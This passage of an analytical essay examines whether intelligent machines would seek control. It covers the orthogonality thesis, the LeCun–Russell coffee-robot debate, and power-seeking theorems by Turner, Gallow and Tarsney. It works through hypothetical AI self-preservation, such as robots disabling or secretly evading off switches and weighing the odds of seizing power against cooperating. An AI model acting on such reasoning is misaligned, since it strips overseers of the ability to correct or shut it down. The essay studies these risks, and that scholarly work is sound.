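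LeCun and Zador come closest to (c) when they say that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This may be true, but it is evidence about animals and humans. They argue that machines differ from both in exactly this respect, so the evidence gives their argument only limited support.

The serious disagreement is over (d), and the skeptics sometimes move from (a) to (d) without seeming to notice. In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador say that intelligence does not provide the goal, and within a few sentences they say that in AI it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". "Whatever goals" is roughly the orthogonality thesis, but "we set" adds the claim that the goals will be the ones we choose.

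They credit the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov with recognising this when he proposed his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Such a law would protect people only if engineers could get a machine to follow it. Because intelligence is separate from goals, a brilliant machine could either follow the law or ignore it.

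LeCun was still making the same argument in 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he told a conference in India that superintelligence will come, though not from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. Asked whether it might dominate the world, he replied that intelligence doesn't guarantee a desire for domination in machines. They would have that desire only if we hardwired it into them, he said, and "of course, we won't do that". His reply assumes that machines will have only the desires people intend to give them. Whether engineers have that much control over a machine's goals is an engineering question that can't be settled from the concept of intelligence alone.

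### Neither cruel nor kind

The orthogonality thesis supports the skeptics' claim that intelligence does not imply a desire for power. By the same reasoning, we can't infer that an intelligent system will be kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second point with a dialogue between two birdlike aliens, whose species evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One hopes that other intelligent species, once rich and advanced enough, would see what they were missing and start to build correct nests and enjoy jokes, since this would require so little of them. The other replies that such species might well add new goals to their existing ones, but would have no reason to choose correct nests or jokes.

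She expects love and friendship to appear in quite a few evolved species. She is less hopeful that an intelligent machine would have them, because it would be made in a way so unlike evolution.

The skeptics' premise that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate applies to love as well. If natural selection gave humans their wish to dominate, it presumably gave them their sympathy too, and a machine that did not evolve that way would lack both. LeCun told a conference that humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, but social life is also a likely source of their concern for one another.

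The skeptics' favourite examples, women and female Asian elephants, show that intelligence can exist without much desire for conquest. But both belong to species that evolved to live with others and care for their young, so their good behaviour may owe a lot to attachments that a machine would not automatically have. Pinker wrote in the earlier of his two essays that AI might naturally develop along female lines, with no desire to annihilate innocents. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, it's hard to see why it would naturally develop along the lines of either sex.

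A skeptic who accepts the thesis therefore has to give up some familiar reassurances, such as the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be too wise to harm us. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* describes people who make this claim, some because they believe that any sufficiently smart being would recognise objective moral truths. Their position is coherent, but it contradicts the orthogonality thesis, so a skeptic cannot hold it while also arguing that intelligence and goals are separate.

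This skeptic also cannot treat a machine's lack of malice as a sign that it will take care of us, because a machine without malice may, like a lawnmower, have no concern for anyone.

LeCun's suggestion that engineers could give machines "moral character" is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since under it someone has to build kindness in. The thesis is also compatible with the skeptics' weaker premise that control-seeking will be rare or easy to stop.

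The orthogonality thesis also limits what the skeptics' opponents can argue. They cannot conclude that a machine will probably be hostile just because it could be, and the Effective Altruism Forum post is right to object when they do. Quanta Magazine explains that Bostrom's own case rests on two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how final goals can be independent of intelligence while behaviour is not. The example has 1,000 machines at each of three levels of intelligence. At every level, 10 machines have a desire to dominate as their final goal. For 400 machines at every level, including those 10, gaining control is the best way to achieve their final goal if they are able to do it.

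Suppose no machine in the least intelligent group can gain control, but 1 in 10 in the middle group and 9 in 10 in the most intelligent group can. Suppose also that this ability doesn't depend on a machine's goal, and that a machine seeks control whenever it can gain it and doing so would best serve its goal.

| Intelligence | Machines that desire to dominate | Machines whose goals control would serve best | Share able to gain control | Machines that seek control |
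|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 400 | 1 in 10 | 40 |
| High | 10 | 400 | 9 in 10 | 360 |

In symbols, if g is the share of final goals that control would serve best and a(i) is the share of machines at intelligence level i that are able to gain it, then the share that seek control is

C(i) = g × a(i)

The value of g is 0.40 at every level, so knowing how intelligent a machine is would not help you predict its final goal. Control-seeking still rises from 0 to 36% because a(i) rises. Pinker would be right to correct anyone who concluded from the last column alone that intelligence makes machines desire power, but his correction would not change the rates of control-seeking.

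The example favors the skeptics by assuming that (a), (b) and (c) are true and that the desire to dominate is rare. But only 9 of the 360 very intelligent machines that seek control desire to dominate. If engineers replaced that desire, in every machine that has it, with a goal that control would not serve, the other 351 would still seek control.

The result depends almost entirely on the 40, an invented number and the one the two sides dispute. If only 2 goals in 100 were best served by control, including the desire to dominate, 18 of the most intelligent machines would seek control, and half of those would desire to dominate. Removing that desire would then halve the problem. Skeptics who think control is seldom worth the trouble, or that makers will choose goals it does not serve, would put the number low. Bostrom, who thinks resources are useful for almost any final goal, would put it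 much higher.

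## Seeking control as a means: the coffee robot and the 2019 exchange

The main reply to the skeptics is that an agent can seek control without wanting it for its own sake. This is why the disputed number in the previous example, the share of goals that control would serve best, matters. The best-known version of the reply concerns a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun publicly debated it in September 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

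LeCun had heard the argument about instrumental goals before 2019. In a Facebook post in early 2016, he wrote that a machine could take over the world only if somebody specifically designed it to be malevolent and unstoppable. Muehlhauser (2016), a former executive director of MIRI, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines. He said that Bostrom and others were worried that many machines would share instrumental goals that would incidentally harm people.

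To explain this, Muehlhauser quoted Russell's point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others, including things people care about, to extremes. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. A car that took this literally would drive at 180 miles an hour. If also told to obey the speed limit, the car would accelerate and brake as hard as it could and swerve in and out of traffic.

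Like Etzioni's file-deleting assistant, though, the car gains no power over anybody. The coffee robot shows better why a machine would seek control.

### The exchange on Facebook

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published LeCun and Zador's article, and LeCun posted a link to it on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread that followed.

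A commenter named Elliot Olds raised the objection first. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because a shutdown would stop it making money. It would also seek power, because power would help it make more. He said he had never seen LeCun address this point.

Russell then put the objection in mathematical form. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next and what reward it gets. Russell said it was trivial to construct a toy MDP in which an agent earns reward only by fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. However small that chance is, the agent's best strategy includes pressing the button, even if it has no hatred,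 desire for power or survival instinct.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond. LeCun restated the coffee robot argument fairly, including that the robot might kill you if you got in its way, and gave five replies. Two were that designers would include safeguard terms in the objective and would keep a way to add more. These depend on how well people can set a machine's goals, which is a separate question. The other three were that the robot's motive ends when the coffee arrives, that people can physically attack a machine, and that a specialised defensive AI would defeat it. LeCun later added that instrumental goals are weaker than built-in ones, and Zador argued that killing people would almost never be the best plan.

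Russell had already told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false". LeCun replied that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He disputed its relevance rather than Russell's mathematics, because he thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards.

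### The coffee calculation

Some invented numbers make the mathematics easier to see. Suppose a robot values one delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 0.01 chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

If the robot can disable the switch without penalty or risk, its expected reward is 1, a gain of 0.01. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the model offsets it, so the best strategy is to disable the switch.

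Now suppose the robot has 100 coffees to fetch, one per round, with the same chance of a shutdown in each round. A shutdown is permanent, so the robot delivers the second coffee only if it survives two rounds, and the hundredth only if it survives all 100. With a working switch, the expected total is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8

With the switch disabled, the expected number of coffees is 100. The gain from disabling it is now about 37.2 coffees, so a penalty for doing so would have to be larger than that to remove the motive. In the single round, any penalty above 0.01 would have been enough.

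The table extends the calculation to tasks of other lengths. All but the last column are based on the assumption that disabling the switch is safe. The last column shows the highest chance of failure at which trying would still be worthwhile if a failed attempt destroyed the robot before it delivered anything.

| Rounds | Expected coffees with a working switch | Expected coffees with the switch disabled | Gain from disabling it | Highest chance of failure worth accepting |
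|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 62.8 | 100 | 37.2 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 1,000 | 901.0 | 90% |

In every row, the robot has the same final goal and no desire to dominate. Its motive to seek control grows because it has more coffee to lose.

### When the motive ends

LeCun's first reply was that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He is right if the task is to bring a single coffee. Staying on after delivery adds nothing to the robot's total reward, so it has no reason to protect itself. This suggests that giving machines short tasks with clear endings is a sensible precaution.

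But the robot's motive to disable the switch lasts as long as its task. After 50 of the 100 rounds, disabling the switch would still gain the robot about 10.9 coffees, and the gain falls to 0.01 only before the last round. People also want machines for long tasks, such as running a warehouse or defending a computer network.

Neither Russell nor Bengio answered this reply directly in the exchange. Russell's examples in *Human Compatible* suggest how he might have answered. He applies the coffee argument to curing cancer, which could take years, and to calculating the digits of pi, which never ends.

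### Attacking the machine

LeCun also argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. The attacker need not be clever, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

This counts against stories in which a machine wins just by being intelligent. However, it addresses whether seeking control would succeed, not whether a machine would have a reason to try, which is the coffee robot's point. A machine's vulnerability protects people only if it makes the attempt likely to fail, and being easy to attack can even strengthen the machine's reason to try. If the chance of a shutdown in each round were 5% instead of 1%, the robot would average only about 18.9 coffees over 100 rounds with a working switch, and disabling the switch would gain it about 81.1 more.

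Russell did not answer this point in the exchange either, but in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* he discusses a related proposal, that we could always switch the machine off. In his view, a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compares the proposal to beating AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares, which is correct as an instruction but very hard to carry out.

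Russell's book adds that some systems are already hard to switch off. Smart contracts, for example, are programs that run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. Stopping one can mean taking control of a very large number of machines. Russell thinks a superintelligent system could use that robustness to protect itself.

This answer works only for a machine that is much better than people at anticipating what they will do and can act before they reach the switch. LeCun's point seems strong to me for a less capable machine, such as a 40-kilogram coffee robot that needs charging every night and so could not resist being shut down for long.

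### A machine to stop the machine

LeCun then proposed a second AI, designed solely to neutralise the first. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He had made the same suggestion in his 2016 post, arguing that a rogue machine must use some of its resources to take over the world, while the defender can use all of its resources to stop it. He described the suggestion there as not really serious, and Muehlhauser therefore did not answer it.

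Chess programs show that specialised machines can beat more general minds, but they play on a board, under rules that bind both sides. A machine trying to avoid shutdown could choose a contest that nobody had prepared the defender for. The condition about similar resources also matters, because instrumental convergence predicts that a rogue machine would try to gain resources. Defenders could still make an attempt much riskier, and the last column of the table shows that risk can deter a machine, especially one with a short task.

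Zador similarly suggested that humans might build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell called this idea "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun-rights lobby, would approve. He didn't explain his objection, but Bengio took him to mean that defensive robots could make things worse, because they would carry weapons and could have badly chosen goals.

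LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AI systems. This describes their intended role but doesn't address the worry Bengio attributed to Russell, that they might not keep to that role. A defender rewarded for every day without a rogue AI would also have the same reason as the coffee robot to disable its own off switch.

### How strong an instrumental goal can be

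Later in the exchange, LeCun said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives, and offered orangutans as evidence. Russell did not answer this directly, but the coffee calculation is part of an answer. An instrumental goal matters to the robot exactly as much as it increases the expected number of coffees fetched. That increase is only 0.01 when there is one coffee to fetch, which fits LeCun's description, but over 1,000 rounds it is about nine tenths of the most the robot could achieve.

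People also act on strong instrumental goals. A person with diabetes has no innate desire to inject insulin, but may do it several times a day for decades.

More charitably, LeCun may have meant that you can learn more about what a machine will do from its particular final goal than from a list of goals that most machines share. That is probably true. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will spend much more time near coffee machines than near its off switch. But how reassuring this is depends on which final goals machines turn out to have, and how long those goals take to achieve.

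### Whether killing is the best plan

Zador disputed Russell's claim that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that if the robot is not omnipotent, killing people is risky because they will retaliate. If it is omnipotent, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably close to a set of measure zero, which roughly means that a scenario picked at random would almost never be one of them.

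Russell answered sarcastically that 2 + 2 does not stop being 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Pressing the button was optimal in the MDP he had defined. Zador said that 642 and −638 are a solution to the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 4, but not a natural or likely one. He thought people fixate on killing because it is one of the main solutions that humans default to.

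I think Russell and Zador were each right about their own claims. In Russell's toy model, pressing the button carries no penalty and nobody retaliates, so the model can show that the motive arises without emotion, but not that killing would be a good plan in the real world. Zador's argument about retaliation is serious. In the table, a robot fetching a single coffee should not attempt anything with more than a 1% chance of failure.

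The argument is much weaker against quieter ways of gaining control. Suppose a robot with 100 rounds ahead has a 70% chance of succeeding if it attacks the person who might switch it off, and a 95% chance if it secretly disables the switch. If failure again leaves it with nothing, attacking has an expected value of 70 coffees, disabling the switch 95, and leaving the switch alone 62.8. As Zador says, the robot would not attack anyone, but it would secretly disable the switch. His force field is the same kind of plan. Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off.

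A more recent defence of Zador's side comes from philosophy. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

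Thorstad argues that the first claim does not establish the second, much less the third. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

In the coffee robot example, the second claim follows directly from the first because the robot cares about only one thing. If it also valued the wishes of the person holding the switch at more than 37.2 coffees, it would leave the switch alone for all 100 rounds. Thorstad is therefore right that the example needs an extra assumption about what machines will value. But his own restraint comes from values that intelligence alone would not give a machine, according to the skeptics' premise.

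LeCun concluded more broadly that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied with climate change, which many people regard as an existential threat or close to one. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. The companies pursued profit, and according to Russell they had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. This is a fair counterexample to LeCun's claim, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because companies consist of people with their own ambitions.

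### Russell's fuller answer

*Human Compatible* came out within weeks of the exchange. In it, Russell quotes LeCun as saying that AI systems will have no destructive emotions, such as a self-preservation instinct, unless we build them in, and quotes Pinker on alpha males. He replies to both that a machine will seek survival and resources even if nobody builds in a desire for them, because they are subgoals of whatever objective people do build in. He therefore considers Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, unnecessary. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Russell credits the point about self-preservation to Omohundro.

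Russell thinks that avoiding the problem by giving the machine no objectives would also remove its intelligence. Without an objective, any action is as good as any other, and the machine might as well be a random number generator.

The robot example refutes the claim that seeking control requires a desire to dominate, since one counterexample is enough. But Russell sometimes claims more than the example can support. In the Vanity Fair interview, he said that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. A machine whose goal was to be switched off by noon would have no such reason after noon, and a machine whose goal could be achieved equally well after it was shut down would have none at all. Russell is more careful in parts of his book, where he says that self-preservation is useful for "almost any" original objective.

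Russell's own proposal for safer machines also depends on an exception. In talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he writes that a robot with an objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, but that a robot uncertain about its objective won't behave this way. He describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner would like a coffee, which would be worth 1, and a 40% chance that coffee would make her ill, which would be worth −1. The robot aims to do whatever is good for her.

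- If it fetches the coffee at once, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and she lets it go ahead only when coffee would be good for her, the expected value is 0.6.

Waiting is best, so this robot has a positive reason to leave the switch working. The result depends on the owner knowing what is good for her and on the robot remaining uncertain. If the robot were sure that she wanted coffee, acting at once and waiting would both be worth 1, and any chance that she would press the switch by mistake would give it a reason to stop her.

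So the coffee robot seeks control because it has a fixed objective and is certain of it. Russell calls this arrangement the "standard model" of AI and wants researchers to abandon it. He told LeCun that it covered nearly all AI systems at the time.

Russell also puts the burden of proof on the skeptics. In the article adapted from his book, he complains that they have failed to explain why superintelligent AI will *necessarily* remain under human control. Skeptics don't have to show that much, because they can accept that a takeover is possible as long as they have some other reason to think it very unlikely.

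### The probability that control pays

Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the exchange took place, later wrote a review of it. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he found the debate as a whole very confused. He thought they should have debated *how probable* it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and their beliefs about the machine's likely objective.

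I think this is the right criticism. Russell showed that the probability is above zero and Zador that it is below one, which isn't enough to decide whether to worry. Turner did think the skeptics' article raised a good question: if people choose a machine's objective, why must they choose one that gives it a reason to seek power?

The coffee robots illustrate such a debate. Suppose that disabling a switch takes a robot effort equal in value to one coffee. If 90 customers in 100 want a single coffee and the other 10 want 100 rounds, then disabling the switch is optimal for 10 robots in 100. If the proportions are reversed, it is optimal for 90. If protective measures raise the effort required to the equivalent of 40 coffees, it is optimal for none, because the most any robot could gain is 37.2 coffees. The two sides could then argue about how long real tasks will be and how hard people can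 make it to interfere with a switch.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can fix the problem of giving machines the right values, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk when humanity's existence was at stake. Bengio thought it was unclear whether people could handle the problem, but reasonable to think that they would be able to in the future. Thorstad lists him among the AI pioneers who had expressed significant concern about existential risk by 2023.

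Turner mentioned a second probability that the two sides could have debated, the chance that a machine will *learn* to seek power. This probability can differ from the first, because a trained machine does not always follow the strategy that would earn it the most reward. Turner later warned against treating reward as a machine's goal at all. Reward changes how the machine works inside during training, but the trained machine need not care about reward. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee might end up wanting coffee, wanting to please its owner, or simply repeating movements that worked before.

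LeCun made a related point in the 2019 exchange, saying that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. He said engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it, so they could not spontaneously deviate from the behaviour they had learned. He also said that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. Mounk's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests that this last claim no longer holds.

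## How general the pressure toward control is

Russell's coffee robot shows that one fixed goal can give a machine a reason to seek control. A skeptic can answer that Russell picked a goal with that result and that most goals might not have it. Alexander Turner, who wanted the two sides to debate probabilities, tried to settle whether most goals do with a proof. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which usually includes staying switched on.

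The paper cites LeCun, Zador and Pinker, who suspect that people fear power-seeking machines because they treat machines as if they were human. It instead attributes the tendency to seek power to the structure of the environments in which agents act.

### What the theorem covers

The setting is the Markov decision process that Russell used, in which an agent moves between states of its environment. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

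Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. To measure the power an agent has in a state s, they ask how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = average over R of [(1 − γ)/γ × (V(s) − R(s))]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for an agent that cares more about the future. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

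Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it chooses has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorem is about permutations of a reward function, which assign the same list of rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. They compare this to a vote that the first action cannot lose.

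One version of the result holds for any discount rate, but only under strict conditions that few environments meet. The futures that the first action leaves open must include a copy of every future that the second leaves open, with the states relabelled. The two actions must also lead to parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach in any other way.

Another version needs less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up. If the agent can never leave shutdown, and could settle in several other states by staying on, then most permutations of the reward function make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. Most reward functions that could replace the usual score still make it best to avoid an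 immediate death.

The pressure toward control depends partly on an agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next state has no general tendency to keep its options open, because it gains nothing from choices it could make later. LeCun's coffee-fetching robot is reassuring for a similar reason, since it has no motive left once the coffee arrives.

The result is not true by definition, either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the route to the more powerful position is the best one only a third of the time.

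### A case with four outcomes

A machine can tend to avoid shutdown because staying on leaves it more options. Suppose it can either let people switch it off or stay on and then choose one of three outcomes, A, B and C. The values it assigns to shutdown, A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4.

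You can also count permutations. There are 24 ways to hand out four different values to four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. If staying on leaves n outcomes open, then

P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

With nine outcomes, the probability is already 90%.

Now suppose the machine cannot choose among A, B and C, and will get one of them at random if it stays on. Staying on is then worth the average of the three values. If the distribution is symmetric, that average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so the probability that the machine prefers to stay on falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Its bias toward staying on therefore came entirely from being able to choose later.

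The bias also shrinks if staying on is costly. Suppose the four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the machine must pay a cost c to stop people from switching it off. The probability that staying on is still best is

P = (1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4

This is 75% when resistance carries no penalty (c = 0), about 50% when c is 0.25, and about 27% when c is 0.5. LeCun and Zador's points about physical attack and defensive machines are in effect arguments that c would be high.

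### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results, which cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Real tasks rarely fit that description, and trained systems are rarely optimal. An optimal agent can also have power in a strange sense, because some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet we wouldn't normally say this gives you the power to win the lottery. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

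The paper also acknowledges that it counts every permutation of a reward function equally, although some are more likely than others because designers try to specify good reward functions. It conjectures that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the theorem does not cover this.

A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Its result applies to any procedure that takes a setting as input and makes a choice, provided the procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing the setting can redirect its choice from one group of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to the first group can be changed in n distinct ways to one that leads to the second, then at least n times as many settings favour the second group. In the four-outcome case, the value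 of shutdown can be swapped with that of A, B or C, so n is 3 and at least three quarters of settings again favour an outcome other than shutdown.

The procedure hardly has to resemble intelligence. One of their examples sends Pac-Man into the ghost if its setting is 1 and away from the ghost if its setting is 2 to 6. Another picks at random between death, a cherry and an apple, so Pac-Man survives two times in three. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify, because no setting changes its choice.

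This makes the result much more general but weakens it as a claim about motives. The random procedure "tends to seek power" in the technical sense, but it isn't trying to get anything, so nobody would expect it to deceive its operators or find a way around a locked door. Those behaviours require a system that searches for effective ways to reach a goal, and whether such a system would engage in them depends on the goal.

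Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, since people want systems they can direct to many different tasks. But they repeat Turner's warning that a system trained on a reward does not necessarily adopt that reward as its goal. A count of reward functions is therefore not a count of the goals that trained machines would have, and neither count shows how common each goal would be.

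### Random desires and later choices

Philosophers have since asked what would follow if a machine's goals really were random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign each possible world a number for how much she likes it. He assumes that how much we expect her to like a world is the same for every world, that she is as likely to like it more than we expect as less, and that learning how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. He grants random desires for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something picked at random.

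For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. The four-outcome case without the later choice gave the same result. The odds are equal even if the first act would bring her money, technology or a longer life, because she may dislike the world in which she gets them.

Like Thorstad, Gallow objects to the way Bostrom moves from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If the only goal of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent, were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. The reply that hoarding would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent machine already assumes something about the machine's desires,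 because a drawback is something an agent does not want.

Random desires do produce three biases:

- **Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance.** An act with one certain result may be worth a great deal to her or very little, while an act with many possible results is usually worth something in between. The best act on a list is therefore more likely to be one with a certain result.
- **She tends to keep her desires.** Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first prize. If she values the three possible results independently, keeping her desires is best two times in three.
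- **She tends to choose acts that allow more choices later.** This is the bias in the four-outcome case.

Gallow shows that the last of these can conflict with a wish to survive, even though it sounds like one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All her plans but one begin with a round of roulette, so random desires will probably lead her to play, other things being equal.

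The biases also don't clearly make Sia more likely to kill everyone. Other people create decisions for her to make, so a world without them might offer her fewer choices. An attempt to exterminate them would leave a lot to chance, because its outcome would depend on how they responded. Gallow adds that a bias can make a choice more likely without making it likely. If you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is not at all likely to pick either.

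Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

The best reply to Gallow is to reject the assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are independent. With goals that people can describe, they rarely are. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will value two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, even if it is raining in one and sunny in the other. Its goal links its attitudes to a vast number of worlds, and in most of them more metal and energy would mean more paperclips. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point with drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to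 stop for fuel at some point. Gallow's Sia is more like a driver with a separate, random attitude to every possible journey, who might well dislike the ones that include a stop for fuel.

This seems a good reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim to know nothing about the machine's goals, because they are assuming that it will want as much as possible of something in the outside world. A machine that wanted one quart of milk would also link many worlds together, but would have little use for more metal. Gallow concludes that finding out how dangerous such machines are will take empirical work on which desires, if any, they are likely to have.

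### When more power is the better option

Tarsney also studies agents with random goals but does not assume independence. He mainly requires that swapping the values of different outcomes produces an equally likely goal. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. For example, an agent that can make a coin land heads with any probability from 0 to 1 has more power over the coin than one that can only toss it fairly.

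Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second would and something else besides. If the first option widens the range of what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept some small risk or sacrifice to get it.

Survival is roughly the kind of thing that is useful for every goal, because a living agent can act or do nothing, whichever serves its goal, while a dead one can only do nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Money and energy fit less neatly, because Tarsney has to idealise a good deal to treat them as useful for every goal.

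Real options are seldom so easy to compare, since taking one usually means losing something that another would have allowed. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, but an example with four outcomes and two options is enough to show the idea. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected value that two different agents can get from each option.

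| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to satisfy wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to satisfy wants a better chance of the one good outcome. You therefore cannot say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent it is.

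But both agents would want to be able to choose any outcome with certainty. Tarsney calls this absolute power and argues that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence will help to predict what future machines do if they have a good chance of getting such power, but it may predict very little if they have many rivals and even the strongest cannot hope to come close.

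Tarsney lists two exceptions, and a skeptic's best reply is to build on them. An agent may not be tempted if it can already expect a very good result without seeking power, or if seeking power would cost it a lot. Suppose success would be worth 1 to a machine, a failed attempt 0, and continued cooperation with people s. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth making only when

p > s

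Two machines could both be able to gain near-absolute power while only one has reason to try. A machine that could expect to get 95% of what it wants through cooperation would need a better than 95% chance of success to justify seizing power. A library assistant that only wants to answer readers' questions well might be in this position. A machine that wants to turn the solar system into paperclips could expect almost nothing from cooperation, so even a poor chance of seizing power might be worth taking.

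Tarsney also says that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent showing power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but ignorance alone is a poor basis for such odds. Gallow's assumptions also make Sia exactly as likely to prefer gardening to gathering resources as the reverse, and nobody would treat that as a forecast. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real machines will be random or close to random, only that the thesis about power contains a "non-trivial grain of truth".

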